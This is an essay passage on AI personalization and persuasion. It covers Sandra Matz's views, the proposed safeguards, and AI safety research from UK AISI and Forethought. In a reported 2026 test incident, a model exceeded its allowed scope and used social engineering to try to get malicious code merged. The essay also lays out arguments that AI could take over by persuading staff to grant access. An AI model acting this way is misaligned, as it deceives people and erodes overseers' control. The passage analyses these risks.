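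In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for users in the United States. It labeled the ads, placed them below the answers, and said they would not influence the answers. A personality profile adds little in this setting, because someone who asks how to sleep after a divorce has already told the company what they need in more detail than any Big Five score could. An agent that took payment from sellers and then bought products for its user would be more worrying than a labeled ad, because the user might never see an ad or an alternative.

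### Democracy

A campaign that knows voters' values can give each of them a different reason to support the same candidate. It can also use their fears. Matz told Cox that once she understands what terrifies someone, "I can play into that" without the person knowing. Journalists and opponents would struggle to answer such messages because they might never see them. But tailoring added little to the effect of political messages in the largest experiments, and appeals to the audience's values did worse than plain persuasion.

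Cambridge Analytica is the usual example of this danger. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, used a Facebook personality quiz to collect data on users and their friends, then passed it to the firm. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. The firm's executives boasted that they could target American voters by personality.

Cambridge Analytica's known achievements are much less impressive. It worked for Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican nomination, and then for Donald Trump, who won the presidency. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that the firm's executives conceded that it had not used personality profiles for Trump. Britain's data protection regulator ended its investigation in 2020 after finding that the firm built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools and that some staff worried about their leaders' public claims. Nobody has shown that its targeting changed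 the result of an election. The scandal is good evidence that a company could misuse personal data on a huge scale, but not that psychological targeting wins votes.

Campaigns also used AI-made ads in the November 2026 US midterms. This is evidence that ads have become cheaper to produce, but not that they were tailored to individuals, since a campaign can show a single AI-made video to a whole state. Evidence of individual tailoring would have to include the different versions of an ad and a record of who received each.

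Matz's other fear for democracy is the loss of a shared reality. If everyone's feed shows them only what they already believe, people have no common facts to discuss, and she thinks this will make them more narrow-minded. She extends the point to culture. An AI could make a different James Bond movie for each viewer, and everyone might love theirs, but they couldn't talk about it with anyone else.

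Matz's worry about losing common ground is in tension with her worry about sameness. An agent that steers everyone toward the same popular movies makes people less distinctive, but it also gives them something in common. A personalized agent protects individual taste better but does less to preserve common ground. Both fears can be justified, but mostly about different systems, and fixing one problem may make the other worse.

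Recent evidence also goes against the idea that feeds mainly show people what they agree with. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports a study in which X's algorithm favored posts that clashed with users' values, especially for left-leaning users. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they dislike, and the algorithm counts the replies as interest. In Matz's account, the algorithm serves people's preferences, but one that rewards any reaction can do the opposite. "Echo chamber" is therefore the wrong description of at least one major platform, though this doesn't restore a shared reality, since two people can see different feeds and both be angry.

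It also bears on her most original proposal, an "explorer mode" for Facebook. Matz told Cox that Facebook knows what a fifty-year-old Republican farmer in Ohio sees, so it could let her view his feed. She expects that people wouldn't use the feature often, and that someone appalled by another person's feed might feel disgust instead of the empathy she had hoped for, and become more fixed in their own views. The X study gives her some reason to worry, because users there already see plenty of views they oppose and respond by arguing. Matz would try to design the feature around the person, not the topic, and says she'd want the option even if few people used it.

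### Mental health

Matz is more hopeful about mental health than about choice or democracy. In *AI could revolutionize the future of mental health care*, Matz (2025) writes that more than one in five American adults has mental health problems and that fewer than half of those who need professional treatment get it. She wants AI to help by detecting problems early and giving people something to talk to.

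Software on a phone or watch would give early warning of depression by learning what is normal for someone and detecting changes, such as worse sleep, fewer calls or more time at home. It could then alert the person, or a sibling or spouse they had chosen in advance. Matz argues that this matters because people with depression often withdraw when they most need to reach out. She stresses that such a system wouldn't diagnose anyone, and that someone who is moving less may be on vacation.

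False alarms could still be a serious problem. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are becoming depressed, and that the system catches 70 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of everyone else. It would send 35 correct alerts and 95 false ones. That error rate might be acceptable if the system only suggests privately that users check in with themselves, but it is harder to justify if the system messages a user's sister. These figures are invented, but the problem will arise whenever most users are well.

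The same signals could also be used to exploit people. Matz points out that people in emotional distress use "I" and "me" more often, and software can count those words as easily for an advertiser as for a doctor. In the IMD article, the business researcher Sam Kirshner cites an allegation from *Careless People*, a memoir by Sarah Wynn-Williams, that Facebook let beauty and weight-loss companies target teenage girls right after they deleted a selfie. If true, this comes much closer to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation than an ad written for extraverts does, because it targets girls when they feel worst about themselves. None of the tailoring experiments described earlier tested that kind of timing, so their small effects don't rule out a large effect from ads timed this way.

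Matz bases her case for chatbot therapy on the shortage of therapists. On Coaching for Leaders, she says there are 13 professional therapists for every 100,000 people looking for treatment. The World Health Organization's figure is for all mental health workers per 100,000 people in the population, so the shortage is severe but less extreme than she says. A chatbot costs far less than the $500 a week she cites for a human therapist, and it is available at 2 a.m. She writes that about 70 percent of conversations with AI therapists happen outside office hours. She wants chatbots to complement therapists, not replace them.

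She also says that chatbots, even if imperfect, are "certainly better than not having any care at all". That is too strong, because a chatbot can make someone worse. Matz herself mentions a teenager who died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with AI characters. She claims that an AI therapist is hard to tell apart from a human one, but an AI can sound like a therapist without helping the patient.

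When people depend on a few companies for chatbot therapy, a flaw or a hack in one widely used model could affect millions of them at once, whereas a bad human therapist harms only their own patients. Matz also imagines OpenAI shutting off ChatGPT overnight and leaving users without support they had come to rely on. Such a failure would do more harm as chatbot therapy becomes more successful.

Her last worry is that AI companions will crowd out other people. On Top Traders Unplugged, she describes children who grow up talking mostly to polite chatbots and never learn to handle a playground fight. That is a prediction, but there is some evidence from companions already in use. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports research that found both the benefit Matz hopes for and the harm she fears. Whether the benefit outweighs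 the harm probably depends on what the companion replaces. The risk is small for someone with no therapist and nobody to call at night, but a teenager who starts seeing friends less often may lose a great deal even while feeling better.

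## Her proposed safeguards and how her concern compares with AI safety research

Matz used to put more faith in informed consumers. Privacy laws in Europe and California try to protect people by telling them what companies do with their data and letting them refuse. On Coaching for Leaders, Matz says that people need this control, but that watching her own behavior made her much more pessimistic about it. She has thought about privacy almost every day for more than a decade, but she still hits "accept all" when her baby is crying and she needs to find something online. She told Cox that data literacy is necessary but not sufficient, because checking the terms of every app would be a full-time job.

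Her remedies therefore try to protect people who take no steps to protect themselves. Most of them deal with stored data, so a chatbot that draws inferences during a conversation is a hard case for them. Suppose a woman asks a travel company's chatbot for a cheap flight to Lisbon and mentions that she hasn't seen her sister since their mother's funeral. The chatbot infers that family matters to her, an inference language models can already make roughly. Its next reply recommends a more expensive apartment with room for everyone she loves, payable on credit. The company bought no data about her, and it deletes the conversation that evening.

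### Defaults, and data that stays on the phone

Most services track people unless they opt out. Matz would reverse this and let companies collect personal data only from people who opt in. If 5 percent of users ever changed the setting, a company could track 950 of every 1,000 people under an opt-out rule and 50 under an opt-in rule. To track more, it would have to convince people that tracking makes the product better, which Matz thinks some companies could do. On Top Traders Unplugged, she describes turning off her YouTube history as an experiment and finding it so annoying that YouTube could probably win her back.

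The host, Kevin Coldiron, objected that this would end like cookie banners, with people agreeing to anything to get into their email. Matz agreed. She would like the most prominent button to protect privacy, but that doesn't help if a company refuses to serve anyone who presses it. She left that problem to regulators and competition.

An opt-in rule for data collection does little to limit the travel chatbot, because the woman has to type something to get a flight. A better rule would let the chatbot use her words to find a flight, but require her to opt in before it used them to choose a sales pitch. This would be hard to enforce, since the larger apartment may be both a sales pitch and what she wants.

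Matz prefers a technical solution, federated learning, which means training a shared model on people's own devices so that the raw data never leaves them. She uses Netflix to illustrate how it could work:

1. Netflix sends its current recommendation model to each phone.
2. The phone runs the model on the owner's viewing history and recommends movies.
3. The phone compares the model's predictions with what the owner actually liked, and works out how to adjust the model's weights.
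4. It sends Netflix the adjustments and keeps the history.
5. Netflix averages the adjustments from many phones, updates the shared model and sends it out again.

If one weight is 0.50 and three phones send changes of +0.06, −0.02 and +0.02, the average is +0.02 and the new weight is 0.52. Matz told Cox that Apple trains its Siri voice assistant in a similar way, without collecting everyone's speech on a central server.

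On Top Traders Unplugged, she compares the adjustments to updated coefficients in a regression and says that they tell the company nothing about the underlying data. That is too strong. In a simple weighted-sum model, like the one for predicting extraversion from Likes, the phone changes each weight by

change in wᵢ = η × (actual rating − predicted rating) × xᵢ

Here η is a small constant that sets how fast the model learns, and xᵢ is 1 for a movie the person has watched and 0 for any other. Only the weights for watched movies change, so anyone who sees a single phone's adjustments can tell which movies the person has watched. Engineers can prevent this by combining many phones' adjustments before the company sees any of them, and by adding random noise. Matz was more careful when she told Cox that federated learning leaves personal data "somewhat protected".

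Federated learning wouldn't prevent targeting even if it kept personal data perfectly secret. It moves the profiling onto the user's phone, but the profile can still be used to influence them, which is why users keep their recommendations. A company could send every phone ten ads and a rule to show the frightening one to anxious people. The company wouldn't know which users were anxious, at least until they clicked on that ad.

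Federated learning does prevent the misuse of a central database. A company can't leak or sell a viewing history it never collected, and a lender can't use that history to turn someone down. Matz argues that most companies would benefit too, because breaches are expensive and embarrassing, except those whose business is selling data, which would have no reason to switch voluntarily. She told Cox that mandating the technology is more promising than trusting companies.

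The travel chatbot probably runs on a model too large for a phone, so the woman's words go to the company's servers anyway. A smaller model on her phone could make the same pitch. It could also work for her and filter out pitches from others, but that depends on who gives it instructions.

### Cooperatives, the "evil Steve" test and antitrust

Data cooperatives address that problem more directly. They belong to their members, who pool their data for a shared purpose, and they have a fiduciary duty, meaning they are legally required to act in their members' interest. Matz's favorite example is a Swiss health cooperative that studies multiple sclerosis. Patients contribute their data, and so do healthy people, for comparison. The cooperative finds patients whose symptoms developed in similar ways, checks which treatments helped them, and suggests one to a member's doctor, who reports back on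 the result. Members can benefit right away instead of waiting for a drug company to develop a treatment.

Few such cooperatives exist, and Coldiron looked for one to join without success. Someone has to organize hundreds or thousands of people, usually with no prospect of profit. Matz likes a suggestion from Sandy Pentland of MIT that credit unions could take on the role, since people already trust them.

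A cooperative that only manages stored data can't control what a chatbot says in the conversation about Lisbon. But it could run its own travel assistant, perhaps on a rented model, and owe its members the same duty when the assistant advises them. The assistant might still suggest the larger apartment, but only if its best estimate was that the woman would be better off. Of all Matz's remedies, this comes closest to solving the chatbot problem, because the message would serve the member's goals, though it is probably also the hardest to set up.

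The "evil Steve" test is far easier. Matz heard about it from a friend at Apple, where teams apparently have to imagine that a new chief executive takes over tomorrow and wants to exploit the users. If the team would then be uncomfortable collecting the data, it redesigns the product. Matz likes that everyone does this together, because the one colleague who keeps bringing up risks usually isn't popular.

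The travel company has no database for an evil Steve to misuse, but he could add a line to the chatbot's instructions telling it to offer credit to anyone who sounds lonely. The change would reach every customer that day. The test can cover this if teams also ask who can change the instructions and whether anyone outside the company would notice. But the test is voluntary, and a company that already has an evil Steve won't run it.

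Matz also supports breaking up large technology companies and enforcing antitrust law more strictly, so that no company gathers so much data and power. She told Cox that she has become more optimistic about this as policymakers catch up with advocates such as the law professor Tim Wu. She answers the objection that smaller companies would lack the data to innovate by saying that nobody knows whether that's true and that constraints can push companies to innovate in other ways.

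Breaking up companies would hardly affect the travel chatbot, since a small firm can learn as much from one conversation as a large one can. More competition might make its sales pitches more aggressive. Antitrust would help more if it separated lines of business. A company that runs a general assistant and is barred from selling ads or travel has less reason to steer anyone toward an apartment.

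### Regulating advertisers and platforms

In their 2024 paper on ChatGPT, Matz and her co-authors argued for regulating the advertisers and platforms behind personalized messages. Telling people that AI wrote a message didn't seem to weaken its effect, so labels may not protect them. Auditors would struggle to check messages one by one, because each person sees something different and a model can write faster than anyone can review. The researchers proposed holding the sending account or the hosting platform to a standard of truthfulness across all its messages. Without such a standard, they expected an arms race between auditing software and advertisers trying to evade it.

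A truthfulness standard wouldn't catch the travel chatbot, which told no lies. But regulators could test how it treats different people without reading any real customer's messages. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 conversations that are identical except that half mention a funeral. If the chatbot offers credit in 30 percent of those and 10 percent of the others, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. A company could try to recognize the test accounts and behave well for them, so auditors would have to disguise those accounts. Still, individually tailored messages are easier to audit than the 2024 paper suggests, if the auditor can talk to the system.

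Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behavior, whether or not the company intended it to, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

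The travel chatbot would probably fall outside both bans. Overpaying for an apartment is unlikely to count as significant harm, and grief is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. A chatbot that pushed high-interest loans on people already deep in debt would be much closer to being banned.

### When the model itself is the persuader

All of these remedies address the danger of people using AI on other people. Matz does not discuss AI escaping human control in her interviews with Cox or Coaching for Leaders, where she sets out many of her proposals. She comes closer to the subject when she worries that cautious algorithms narrow people's tastes. Nobody would have planned that harm, but she still treats it as a flaw in what companies optimize for.

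AI safety researchers study planned and unplanned influence together. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarizes two years of work by the Human Influence team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, including this year's experiments in which AI was more persuasive than expert humans.

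In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the team's research, Gausen (2025) divides influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. In studies that followed people over time, participants sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Moderately relationship-seeking models created the strongest attachment. Gausen argues that training models to satisfy short-term preferences may be part of the problem. If so, people could become dependent on a chatbot even if no one at the company intended it, and an evil Steve test that looked only for bad intentions would miss this.

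The institute also lists examples from outside its experiments. State-linked workers have used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, extremists have used it to recruit, and influence operations have used it to write in many languages. These cases fit Matz's worry about cheap influence, though AI seems to provide mainly volume and disguise, and the descriptions don't suggest that the users needed a personality profile.

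One incident in the institute's own testing doesn't fit her framework. In the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what the testers had allowed and used social engineering, meaning tricks to win someone's cooperation, to try to get the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. No advertiser or campaign had asked it to do this, and stricter rules on personal data would probably not have helped, since much of an open-source maintainer's work is public. The incident involves both human influence and autonomous systems, which UK AISI lists as separate areas of risk.

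### The argument about superhuman persuasion

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, makes the broader case for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The argument has five steps:

1. AI is already within the human range at persuasion.
2. It could go well beyond the best humans, and fairly soon.
3. Many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI to take over depend on superhuman persuasion.
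4. Such persuasion could be catastrophic even without a takeover, for example by spreading false beliefs during a critical period or fixing people in preferences they wouldn't have chosen on reflection.
5. So people should do much more to prevent and counteract it.

Linch defines persuasion very broadly to include lying, choosing which true facts to present, shaping what people pay attention to, and changing what they think others will do, such as convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. "Superhuman" means clearly better than the best people at several of these, such as an AI that is better at politics than Bill Clinton. Superhuman persuasion doesn't require hypnosis or a sentence that nobody can resist.

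Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, objects that if these models were as persuasive in the world as in experiments, the effects should be visible by now, since any political campaign or intelligence agency can use them. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that real influence is harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

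Linch accepts much of this. Linch (2026) concluded in an earlier article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, that AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals in the real world. The December article places mid-2026 models between the average person and the average professional in real-world persuasion. Part of the evidence is that software engineers adopted AI very quickly, while jobs built on persuasion have adopted it at about the normal rate for office work. That is a useful clue, although salespeople may have other reasons to be slow, such as clients who don't want to talk to a machine.

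The lack of real-world effects is stronger evidence against mass persuasion than against the takeover argument. A campaign has to win the attention of millions of uninterested people, while an AI working inside a company already has its colleagues' attention and may need only one of them to approve a change or hand over a password. If the AI had a 5 percent chance of persuading any given employee and could approach 50 of them independently, it would have a 92 percent chance of persuading at least one. But if 30 percent of the employees it approached reported the attempt, its chance of succeeding before the first report would be only 5/35, or about 14 percent. These invented numbers show why even modest persuasive skill could be dangerous, and why getting people to report strange requests may matter more than teaching them to resist.

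Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI might not need to manipulate people. It could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both itself and a person, then honestly explain why the person should take them. For example, an engineer might give an AI wider access because it saves her hours of work. Each such decision could be reasonable, yet together they could leave people with less control than they meant to keep. Rules against deception, including Article 5, wouldn't cover this.

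Another version of the worry doesn't assume superhuman skill. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that existing persuasion is limited by personal interaction time. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than ads do, and AI can give everyone a companion, which no campaign can do. It could therefore change opinions a great deal if people spend enough time with it. Matz also argues that AI removes a bottleneck, but she means the labor of writing messages rather than time with someone trusted. The paper's argument is more convincing, since writing was rarely the main obstacle. It also fits the institute's findings on attachment better than a focus on one-off messages does.

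The weakest part of Linch's case is the timing. Evolution shaped people to persuade and to resist persuasion far more than it shaped them to do mathematics, so human persuasion may be harder for AI to surpass. A note added to the December article gives Linch's updated view that superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research, and puts more weight on pausing AI development. This change weakens the third step somewhat, because an AI that could do all AI research might find routes to power that depend less on persuasion.

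### Company safety frameworks

The large AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards those abilities require. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons such as biological agents, and model autonomy, but the company removed it in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these measures sets a threshold that could hold back a release.

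The framework now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which of these tests persuasion fails. The last test might exclude slow shifts in public opinion but still cover talking an engineer into handing over access to a model. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of topics for further research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company may now see persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

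OpenAI may change the framework again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update as the framework in use. The stated reasons for the rewrite concern cybersecurity, so there is little sign that persuasion will return to the framework.

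Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to Matz's concern, although the threshold is for severe, large-scale harm and would not apply to an ordinary manipulative ad. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy, which it has since revised, that it recognized the risk of highly persuasive models but did not understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it.

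All three companies have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code requires them to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and lists loss of control as a separate one.
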